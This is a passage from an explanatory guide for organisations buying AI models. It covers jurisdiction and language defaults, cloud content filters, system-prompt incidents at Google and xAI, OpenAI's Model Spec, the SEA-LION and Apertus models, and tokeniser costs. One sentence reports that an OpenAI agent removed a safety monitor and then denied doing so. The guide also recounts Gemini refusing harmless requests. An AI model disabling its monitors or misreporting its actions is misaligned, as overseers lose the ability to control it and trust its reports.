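The Board tested the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, without the optional filters, so the results don't show what people see in the companies' own apps. Its system prompt told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and a product with a more cautious prompt might refuse more.

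The percentages in the table may be out of date, because several of the model versions are from 2025 and developers have released newer ones since. The pattern has probably not disappeared, because in a later experiment Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between China and other settings in newer American models.

Meta, which makes one of the ten models, funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that separate trustees manage. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. Meta's model, Llama 4 Maverick, had one of the wider gaps, so there is no obvious sign that the Board favoured it.

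Published criticism has focused more on the Board's influence than on its methods. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) noted that the Board wants to extend its work beyond Meta, but that no other company has publicly shown interest and the Board has no formal way to influence the firms it tested. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, took the findings seriously but stressed that their cause is still unknown. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reported that the Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response and got no immediate reply.

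### Whose law should a model follow?

A buyer has to decide which country's speech law should limit its model, regardless of what caused these refusals. The flyer against the king of Thailand illustrates three possible answers.

If an Australian student wants the flyer for a march in Brisbane, the model should write it. Thai law is no reason to refuse, because she will print the flyer and hand it out under Australian law.

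A charity in Brisbane wants its staff to hand out the flyer in Bangkok. Thai law will apply to them there, so the model should warn the charity clearly. An unexplained refusal would be worse, because the charity might write the flyer itself without learning of the danger.

**The provider's country.** If the same student uses a chatbot run by a company in Bangkok, the company could face prosecution for what the chatbot produces, so it has good reason to block the flyer for everyone. The student can use another provider, or download a model and run it in Australia.

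For most work, the law of the user's country is the best starting point. The law of the place discussed matters when someone will act there, and the provider's law is worth checking before signing a contract. A history teacher in Brisbane who asks about the Thai monarchy isn't acting in Thailand, so Thai law shouldn't restrict the answer.

This rule is harder to accept when the user lives in Bangkok. The Board argues that laws against criticising governments conflict with international human rights law, and that companies should look for ways to respect human rights even where national law conflicts with them. A Thai newspaper that buys a model can't ignore Thai law, but it can ask its provider to block no more than the law requires and to tell readers when the law is the reason for a block.

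OpenAI has promised something close to this for ChatGPT. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to marking each response that omits something for legal reasons, stating the type of information and why it was removed. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, only encouraged businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles. The company reorganised those rules in October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, so a buyer should check the current wording.

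Such a notice also works only when the company knows it has removed something. If training has made a model reluctant to criticise the Thai king, no notice will appear, because no legal requirement caused the omission. The buyer would have to test for that reluctance with prompts that state both where the user is and where the flyer will go.

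## Default settings: what a model does when nobody tells it otherwise

Few people tell a chatbot which country they live in before asking it a question, so the answer depends on the model's defaults. A model learns some of these in training, such as the country whose law it assumes, its spelling and units, and its moral outlook. Others come from the system prompt or the deployment filters. A buyer needs to know where a default comes from because the remedies differ. One sentence in a system prompt may correct the assumed country, while loosening a filter may require the provider's permission.

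### The country a model assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses used. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the annotator on 83% of them.

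| System prompt | American models, English: US rules | American models, Chinese: China's rules | Chinese models, English: US rules | Chinese models, Chinese: China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Be helpful and concise | 30.0% | 44.6% | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| Give only one answer | 69.6% | 58.8% | 81.1% | 46.1% |

*Share of answers that relied on one country's rules, from Wang and Suresh.*

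Which country's rules a model applied depended much more on the language of the prompt than on the developer's nationality. American models almost never applied American rules to a Chinese prompt. Chinese models applied American rules to 81% of English prompts when they had to give a single answer. The effect of language was in the same direction for all seven models under every system prompt.

With no system prompt, about 70% of the answers to English prompts compared several countries or kept to general principles. The instruction to give one answer removed most of this caution. Buyers often write similar instructions to keep answers short, and may not realise that these also push the model to pick a country. The instruction had a less consistent effect in Chinese, where almost half of the Chinese models' answers became generic.

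Across all three conditions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used American rules for 54% of English prompts, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

China is a sensible guess for most people who write in Simplified characters, as these prompts did, but it is wrong for a Chinese-speaking student in Canada. English is a much weaker clue, since people in dozens of countries use it to deal with their governments. The prompts were bare phrases, while a real question may mention a currency or a government agency, so models may identify the user's country more accurately in ordinary use.

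### A question about dismissal

Suppose a woman who has worked for three years at a large company in Sydney asks a model, "My employer dismissed me today without giving a reason. Is that legal, and how long do I have to challenge it?" The right answer depends on the country, which she doesn't mention.

| Country | Does the employer need a good reason? | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States (most states) | Usually not, though some reasons, such as race, are illegal | No general claim for unfair dismissal; 180 or 300 days for a federal discrimination charge |
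| Australia | Yes, for most employees with her length of service | 21 days to apply to the Fair Work Commission |
| Germany | Yes, in firms with more than ten employees | Three weeks to sue after receiving written notice |
| China | Yes, one that the Labour Contract Law allows | One year to apply for arbitration |

If she asks in English and the model assumes American law, she may conclude that her employer did nothing wrong and give up. If she asks in Chinese and the model assumes Chinese law, she may think she has a year and miss the 21-day deadline. Each answer could be correct about the law it describes, so a reviewer who checked only for factual errors might approve both.

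A better answer would ask where she works or state at the start which country's law it describes. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, fails an answer that treats an American concept as universal when the question doesn't point to any country. One such concept is at-will employment, under which an employer can dismiss someone without a reason. The answer can still pass if it prominently labels the information as American or tells the user to check local rules. If the question mentions the NHS, Britain's health service, the answer should use British rules. A buyer could adapt this scoring rule to its own country by changing the list of clues that show which country a question is about.

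If every user's employer is in the same country, the system prompt can easily name that country. An Australian union, for example, could write that its members work in Australia and that answers should follow Australian law. A union with members in several countries would do better to have the model ask each user which country applies.

Stating the country doesn't guarantee that the model knows its law. *CrossLex* (2026), a legal benchmark covering 55 issues, includes wrong answers that confuse one jurisdiction's rules with another's. *Place Matters* (2025) used legal questions set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney to compare how often models invent law for each city. It required the model to cite and summarise a specific provision, which a reviewer can then check. The Australian union could require the same of its model during testing.

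### Whose opinions a model resembles

To study a model's moral outlook, researchers often give it questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. One simple measure is

Overlap = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i and qᵢ is the share of the model's runs that did. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, while the model says yes 90% of the time, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Published studies use various measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

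Models' default answers often match opinion in the United States most closely. Wang and Suresh cite work by Durmus and colleagues (2024) that found the closest match with the United States and parts of Western Europe. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of ten models with 20 countries, in which the models generally took a moderate position between cultures and again matched the United States best.

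The language of the prompt can change these opinions too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 16 languages and found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts between them. A gap between two languages on one topic may shrink or reverse on another. The researchers grouped the languages by the model's positions and compared the groups with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, such as Western and Islamic. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the median score across 330 versions of the analysis was 0.03. A buyer therefore can't predict a model's views in Arabic from general ideas about Arab culture, and has to test the model on the subjects its users will ask about.

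Survey scores are weak evidence of how a model will behave at work. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* describes research in which small changes to the wording of questions and answers significantly affected models' responses. A buyer also may not want a model that closely matches local opinion. For example, a legal advice line has to help people who want a divorce, even in a country where most people disapprove of it.

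### Instructions that went wrong

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Raghavan (2024) apologised for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and announced that it had paused all images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, gave two causes. Google had tried to make the app show a wide range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google brought back images of people for some paying customers that August, with a newer image model.

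Variety is a reasonable default when someone asks for a picture of a nurse, because the request leaves the nurse's appearance open. It was a mistake to apply it to historical subjects whose appearance is known. Many people at the time suspected that hidden instructions were adding ethnic terms to users' requests. As summarised in Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, Google's account refers only to tuning, which could mean training, written instructions or both. It therefore isn't clear that the default came from written instructions.

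The cause is clearer for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts there. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. These replies stopped within hours.

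xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, called the change unauthorised and explained that it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review, and xAI did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company published Grok's system prompts and added checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

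In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to the code around the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours. Staff tested the instructions and traced the behaviour to lines that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok therefore repeated the extremism in posts it answered. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

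In its July statement, xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model. A buyer who had tested that model the week before would have had no warning. But both faults were in the bot on X, so a company that used the model through the programming interface, with its own instructions, may have avoided them. Reading a published prompt helps only if it belongs to the service the buyer uses. This also applies to American federal buyers, whose vendors may disclose system prompts to show neutrality.

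### What cloud filters block by default

The large cloud providers filter models in different ways. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud described filters for four main categories of content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Classifiers rated each prompt and answer as safe or as low, medium or high severity, and by default the service blocked medium and high. Customers could make the filters stricter or block only high-severity content, but they needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off. Microsoft had trained and tested the filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warned that quality might vary in other languages.

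Google's documentation for Gemini that year listed filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Customers could choose a threshold for each category, and on newer models these filters were off by default. Customers could not switch off Google's separate protections for children.

An application could therefore start blocking different material after moving from one cloud to the other. A law firm that summarises witness statements in assault cases might find that Microsoft's default settings block some of them. Microsoft's self-harm filter was tested in eight languages, and Vietnamese is not one of them, so a Vietnamese helpline would need to check both what the filter blocks and what it misses. The categories are also only broad labels, and the guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited disagreed widely about what counts as harmful.

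Some large buyers rely only on the guardrails their model providers supply. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that the US government does this for the models it offers through its USAI.gov platform.

None of these categories covers criticism of a government. If a model on one of these clouds refuses to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, the filter is probably not the cause, so loosening it is unlikely to help.

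### Changing one thing at a time

A buyer can look for the source of a default by first running the same question several times with no system prompt and the loosest filter settings available. It should then change one thing at a time, keeping the same model version throughout.

| Change | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Name Australia in the dismissal question | The model had been assuming another country |
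| Add the planned system prompt | The written instructions affect the answer |
| Return the filters to their normal settings | The filter affects the answer |
| Run the downloaded weights privately, if available | Something in the provider's service had affected the answer |

Hidden instructions are harder to detect than a filter that returns an error code. OpenAI warned in its 2025 Model Spec that it may insert system messages that businesses using its programming interface don't know about. A model may therefore receive instructions even when a business leaves the system prompt blank.

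Wang and Suresh's experiment shows why the last test is useful. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models on their own machines, and these models also tended to assume the United States in English and China in Chinese. No provider could have added instructions or filters, so training is the likely source of the pattern. Wang and Suresh suggest that English web text often discusses American institutions, and that feedback from American raters may have strengthened the habit, but their experiment can't separate these two influences.

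### OpenAI's published defaults

Some developers publish the defaults they intend their models to have, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models give instructions within those limits, and users direct the model within both. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this order of authority essentially unchanged. Some defaults change only if a user explicitly overrides them, while context alone can override weaker ones.

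Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not choose a side based on what the user might like to hear. By this standard, a user should not get a more favourable account of China's government just because they write in Chinese.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also promised that adapting ChatGPT to a particular place would not override its main principles, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the section containing this promise has not changed. The promise doesn't bind businesses that build on OpenAI's models, so their products may behave differently from ChatGPT.

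The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but a model can fall short of it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Outsiders also can't check every commitment by reading a model's answers, because some concern how OpenAI trains and deploys its models, as the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains.

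The country a model assumes shows how its behaviour can differ from its stated default. Under the 2025 Spec, models should consider where their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions when appropriate. In Wang and Suresh's tests, GPT-5.4 still applied American rules to a quarter of the English prompts, none of which mentioned the United States. A third of the tests instructed the model to give only one answer, which may account for some of this. A buyer can still use the Spec to decide what to test.

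## Fit with a language: Southeast Asia's SEA-LION models

Prompting can't teach a model a language such as Burmese, although one sentence in a system prompt can correct the country that the model assumes. Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people and more than 1,000 languages, and the major models don't support most of those languages, as Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) note in *SEA-HELM*. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has tried to fill the gap with SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open-weight models.

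### From scratch to borrowed models

In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the Singaporean minister Tan (2025) traces SEA-LION to 2023 and a S$70 million national programme. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* dates the launch to November 2023, while the Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) dates it to December.

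AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch, which meant paying to build in general knowledge and reasoning that other developers' open models already had. It soon switched to training foreign models further.

| SEA-LION version | Date | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2023 | None |
| 3 | By April 2025 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) |
| 4 | From August 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (Switzerland) |
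| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 (Google) |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) |

Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the method for version 3 in *SEA-LION*. After small trials to find a good data mixture, they continued pretraining Llama and Gemma on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% computer code. They included the English to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities.

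Some forgetting still occurred, and Llama's score on a test of following English instructions fell from 77 to about 59. Ng and colleagues reversed this loss with post-training and merging, which combines the weights of several versions of a model. The finished model scored 80 on that test, and its average score on Southeast Asian tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.8.

In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version 4 SEA-LION model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, and that Alibaba gave technical support. Alibaba said the model was trained on an additional 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text.

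Test scores suggest another reason for the switch. On *BURMESE-SAN*, a set of Burmese tests (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026), the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 44.6 out of 100, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which is twice the size, scored 23.1. The newer Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.5, but it has 400 billion parameters, too many for most local computers.

The change was less final than the headline about dropping Meta suggests. AI Singapore had already built a version 4 model on Google's Gemma 3, and its newest models use an American base again. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), its technical report, describes two models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each needed less than eight days of extra pretraining on 32 processors. Both then learned by distillation, in which they wrote answers and a much larger NVIDIA model showed them the word choices it would have made at each point. Finally, AI Singapore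 merged the results with NVIDIA's own post-trained models.

### The token premium

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Most start from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and join the pairs that occur most often in a sample until they have a full vocabulary. A common English word becomes one token. A Khmer letter takes up three bytes, so if the sample contained little Khmer, a single letter can be split into several tokens.

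The token premium measures this disadvantage:

Premium = tokens for a text in the target language / tokens for the same text in English.

The text used to train a tokeniser strongly affects how many tokens it needs for each language. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports that a tokeniser trained only on English parliamentary debates needed about 1.82 times as many tokens for French as for English. When French made up a quarter of the training text, the ratio fell to 1.17.

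Serval also measured current tokenisers on nearly 2,000 sentences of English news and their professional translations. Khmer, Cambodia's main language, had some of the highest premiums. The customer-support service in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) can illustrate what these premiums mean for a buyer. It handles 100,000 chats a month, and each chat in English uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. Suppose every provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, and every model writes 70 tokens a second. The prices are invented, but the speed is close to what AI Singapore measured for one of its models on a fast processor.

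| Language and tokeniser | Premium | Monthly cost | Time to write one reply | English-equivalent content in a 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $240 | 6 seconds | 128,000 tokens |
| Khmer, Google Gemma 3 | 2.43 | $583 | 14 seconds | 52,700 tokens |
| Khmer, OpenAI o200k | 3.24 | $778 | 19 seconds | 39,500 tokens |
| Khmer, Alibaba Qwen3 | 6.27 | $1,505 | 36 seconds | 20,400 tokens |
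| Khmer, Meta Llama 3 | 8.50 | $2,040 | 49 seconds | 15,100 tokens |
| Khmer, Mistral Tekken | 14.32 | $3,437 | 82 seconds | 8,900 tokens |

*Premiums from Serval; the other columns follow from them and the assumptions above.*

The last column concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. With Mistral's tokeniser, a window that holds a long English report would hold only a short one in Khmer.

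Long conversations widen the gap, because many applications resend the whole history with every message. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, where each turn adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens, an English conversation reaches the higher price at turn 41 and a French one at turn 29. At 2.43 times as many tokens as English, a Khmer conversation would reach it at turn 17.

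Real prices per token differ far more than assumed in the table. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* calculates that GPT-4o costs 16 times as much in English as Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, so a model with a high premium can still be the cheaper choice. A low premium can also mislead. The tokeniser in Anthropic's Claude 5 models has a French premium of 1.45, not far above Mistral's 1.31, but it also splits English into more tokens than Mistral's does, so Serval's French text came to 122,000 tokens with Claude and 71,000 with Mistral. Buyers should therefore compare the price of processing the same document, preferably one of their own.

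AI Singapore preferred Gemma for version 3 partly because its tokeniser had more tokens for the region's languages, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. Version 4.8 lost that advantage by keeping NVIDIA's tokeniser, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports a Khmer token premium of about 13 for NVIDIA's tokenisers.

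Replacing a tokeniser is difficult because the model has learned language through the old tokens. Serval tried the simpler step of adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, but the premium only fell from 1.56 to 1.43. AI Singapore suspects that poor tokenisation also limits how much a model learns from extra text in Burmese or Tamil. This is plausible, but its experiments can't confirm it because they didn't change the tokeniser.

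### How to test whether a model knows a language

SEA-HELM is AI Singapore's own benchmark for the region. It covers standard tasks (such as translation and summarising), instruction following, conversation, grammar, culture and safety. It began with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and the 2026 version adds Malay and Burmese.

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. Translations tend to be phrased unnaturally, and their questions may concern life in another country. Susanto and colleagues therefore chose questions originally written in the target language for SEA-HELM where they could, but it still contains many translations. Its original Tamil test of whether one sentence follows from another was machine-translated. For the Burmese tests, Aung and colleagues had native speakers redo several existing translations because their quality was too low.

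Even a well-translated test may need adapting. The English instruction-following test asks for things like capital letters, which Thai and Tamil don't have, so Susanto and colleagues removed such items. They also multiply a model's accuracy by the share of its answers in the right language, so a model that follows 80% of instructions but answers in the right language 75% of the time scores 60%.

SEA-HELM includes KALAHI, a test of cultural knowledge based on 150 situations from daily life that its makers wrote with Filipinos. Models originally chose the most suitable response from a list. In the 2026 version, they write their own, and another model grades it. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the result now depends on how accurately the grading model judges what is suitable in Filipino culture.

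Fluency scores have a similar problem. Linguists and native speakers wrote SEA-HELM's grammar questions, but software scores most of the answers. The benchmark grades summaries by how much their wording overlaps with a reference text, and uses a model to judge conversations. A stiff or oddly formal reply could score well on both. A buyer should have several native speakers read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and mark anything a competent local writer would change.

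People also mix languages and write in dialect. Aung and colleagues kept comments that switch between Burmese and English, and deliberate misspellings that people use to get abuse past moderators. But they wrote all their instructions to the models in formal Burmese and tested only the standard variety, not others such as Rakhine. Their native speakers were mostly university students aged 18 to 25. A clinic in Rakhine State would learn little from the scores about how a model handles its patients' messages.

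Buyers need to test a model's safety behaviour separately in each language they will offer. SEA-HELM now checks whether a model can recognise unsafe or culturally inappropriate prompts and answers. But a model may recognise a dangerous request and still not refuse it, so buyers also need to send it harmful and harmless requests in each of those languages. This matters especially for SEA-LION, because AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the description published with one of the May 2026 models, warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety".

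### Recent scores

SEA-HELM rescales its scores so that guessing earns zero. On two-choice questions, for example, 75% accuracy becomes a score of 50. AI Singapore runs each test eight times and averages the results.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | SEA-LION 4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION 4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
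| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

*SEA-HELM scores from AI Singapore, September 2026.*

The larger model's average rose by 14 points, and Burmese and Tamil account for more than 60% of that rise. NVIDIA's original model was very weak in both, so there was more room to improve. A company that needs a model for Indonesian would gain only about two points. The smaller model was no better than its base in Thai.

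A buyer who looked only at the overall averages would miss that some abilities got worse and that results differed between languages. In recognising unsafe content, the larger model's score fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino, but rose from zero to 65.6 in Tamil. The smaller model scored zero in both Burmese and Tamil.

AI Singapore makes both the SEA-LION models and the SEA-HELM benchmark, so it may have tuned its training towards the skills the benchmark measures. The report also compares version 4.8 only with NVIDIA's models. The best available evidence on how SEA-LION compares with the strongest general models is Aung and colleagues' work on Burmese, which used models from 2025.

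| Model | Burmese score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on | 52.4 |
| SEA-LION 4, built on Qwen3-32B | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 48.1 |
| SEA-LION 4, built on Gemma 3 27B | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.6 |

The best commercial model led the best SEA-LION model by almost 23 points. Claude's result looks unreliable, because the model scored 87.5 for translation, close to the top, but zero for answering questions about a passage. A model that translates Burmese that well can presumably read it, so the zero more likely comes from a problem with the format of its answers. These scores can't be compared with version 4.8's Burmese result, because SEA-HELM has changed since then.

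### Is a regional model still worth choosing?

General models have improved faster than regional training has improved SEA-LION's base models. OpenAI's Burmese score rose by 15 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, whose tested versions are less than nine months apart. SEA-LION's extra training raised Qwen3's score by five points and lowered Gemma 3's by one. Switching on reasoning mode in the unmodified Qwen3 could have raised its score more than the extra training did, although it makes answers slower and longer.

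A newer base model can also outperform a regional model that AI Singapore has just finished. On cultural questions, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 65.6 in Thai and 62.8 in Vietnamese, while the SEA-LION model of the same size scored 49.0 and 50.3. But the SEA-LION model did much better in Malay, scoring 45.4 against Lightning's 30.8, so neither was consistently better on local culture.

Part of the case for regional models is that buyers can run them on their own machines, which they can't do with the strongest general models because those are closed. AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025) describes a quantised version that runs on a laptop and loses less than 0.5% in performance. Burmese users should check that figure, because Aung and colleagues found that this kind of quantisation caused notable losses in some models.

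The extra training may also help most with the task a buyer needs. The Qwen-based model gained only five points overall in Burmese, but its translation score rose by 19. Computer Weekly describes a smartphone service that uses SEA-LION to help migrant workers in Thailand file complaints in their own languages. Such a service relies heavily on translation and may not suffer much from losing a point or two in summarising.

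Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that the Hong Kong company Votee trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000. Votee's founder argues that governments don't need the most powerful models and don't want to depend on a supplier who could cut them off. But a country that builds on foreign open-weight models still depends on others for the next base model.

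AI Singapore's data and tests may stay useful longer than any of its models. It has released more than a trillion tokens of Southeast Asian text, which developers of general-purpose models can also use. Thai speakers would benefit even if those models then overtook SEA-LION in Thai.

For a buyer who can use a cloud service, the strongest general models are the better starting point, at least in Burmese. A buyer who needs to run the model locally should test the regional model against both its unmodified base model and the newest general model of similar size, and choose the regional model if it does best on the buyer's own tasks. SEA-HELM results can't show which model is better in Khmer or Lao, because the benchmark tests neither language.

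### What a regional model inherits from its base

There seems to be no published test of whether SEA-LION models keep the political leanings of their base models. Those leanings could carry over in several ways because of how AI Singapore builds the models.

Bladon and Bent traced Qwen 2.5's preference for China to post-training. A developer can avoid some of the bias added at that stage by starting from a model that has only been pretrained, as AI Singapore did with Nemotron for SEA-LION version 4.8. But AI Singapore then used distillation and merging, which brought in material from NVIDIA's post-trained models. Version 4.5 started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and learned from a larger Qwen model. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that small models can pick up a larger model's preferences this way, so the training could have passed on Alibaba's choices.

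Qwen also influenced the SEA-LION models built on American bases. Ng and colleagues used Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 to generate five million of the training examples for version 3, including the models built on Llama and Gemma.

Training on everyday subjects may also leave a model's behaviour on sensitive ones unchanged. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen 2.5 until its internal activity on harmless text matched that of the post-trained version. The two versions then also matched on other subjects, but still differed sharply on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure with Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap. The experiment measured internal activity, not answers, so it gives only a hint of what would happen if AI Singapore trained Qwen on Thai recipes and Malay housing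 questions.

Training aimed at the sensitive subjects can have a large effect, as Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek model showed. So whether SEA-LION's training changes how Qwen answers political questions probably depends on how many of the training examples concern politics and who wrote the answers.

Cultural knowledge is easier to track. The larger version 4.8 model improved on cultural questions in all seven languages, with its Vietnamese score, for example, rising from 35.5 to 50.8. But a model can correctly answer questions about how people behave at a Vietnamese wedding without reflecting Vietnamese views on marriage, so SEA-HELM's cultural tests are weak evidence of whose moral outlook a model has.

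A buyer can check whether a regional model has inherited bias from its base model by asking both the same questions. A publisher in Hanoi, for instance, could ask Qwen3.6 and the SEA-LION model built on it, in Vietnamese and in English, who owns the disputed islands in the South China Sea. If both models keep giving China's position, then even if the SEA-LION model writes good Vietnamese, its regional training has not removed that position.

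## A model built to a country's law: Switzerland's Apertus

SEA-LION inherits much of its behaviour from the foreign models it starts from, whereas Switzerland trained a model from scratch, which takes longer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Swisscom (2025), a partner in the project, announced that the licence allows commercial use. Apertus is a fully open model, so its developers also published the training code, scripts that rebuild the training data, and copies of the model saved during training.

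The developers wanted Apertus to respect copyright and data-protection law from the start. They had both Swiss law and the European Union's AI Act in mind, although Switzerland is not an EU member.

### Opt-outs and personal data

A website can list what crawlers should not collect in a file called robots.txt. Developers who follow these files usually apply the version that was in place when the crawler visited. So if a newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 may still be in training collections.

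Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied opt-outs retroactively, as they explain in *Apertus*, the model's technical report. They listed the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They read each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025, then went through every crawl back to 2013 and removed whatever the file blocked. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

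The method has gaps. The developers treated a missing file as permission, and they didn't check sites outside the two lists. An article could also stay in the collection after its publisher opted out if another site had copied it.

Honouring opt-outs may also give state-controlled news a larger share of the remaining text, because a newspaper that sells subscriptions has more reason to block AI crawlers than a state news agency that wants readers everywhere. No one seems to have published a measurement of this for Apertus, but outsiders could make one because the filtering code is public.

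To remove personal data, the developers searched for email addresses, internet addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. This method doesn't recognise names, so it would leave a web page about a named person's illness unchanged. In manual tests, the finished model consistently refused to give information about private individuals, but did so less reliably when a name resembled a celebrity's.

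People can also ask the developers to delete their data. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the description published with the July 2026 version, explains that the developers update their data filters and release new weights at least twice a year, and advises users to download them every six months. A buyer who follows this advice loses some of the stability of a downloaded model, because each new version needs testing. New weights may also retain some of what the model learned from deleted data, because version 1.5 continued the training of version 1.0.

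### Preventing word-for-word copying

A model that recites a novel or a private letter can cause legal trouble even if its developer collected the text lawfully. To reduce this risk, the developers used a method called goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the pretraining calculation:

Loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ),

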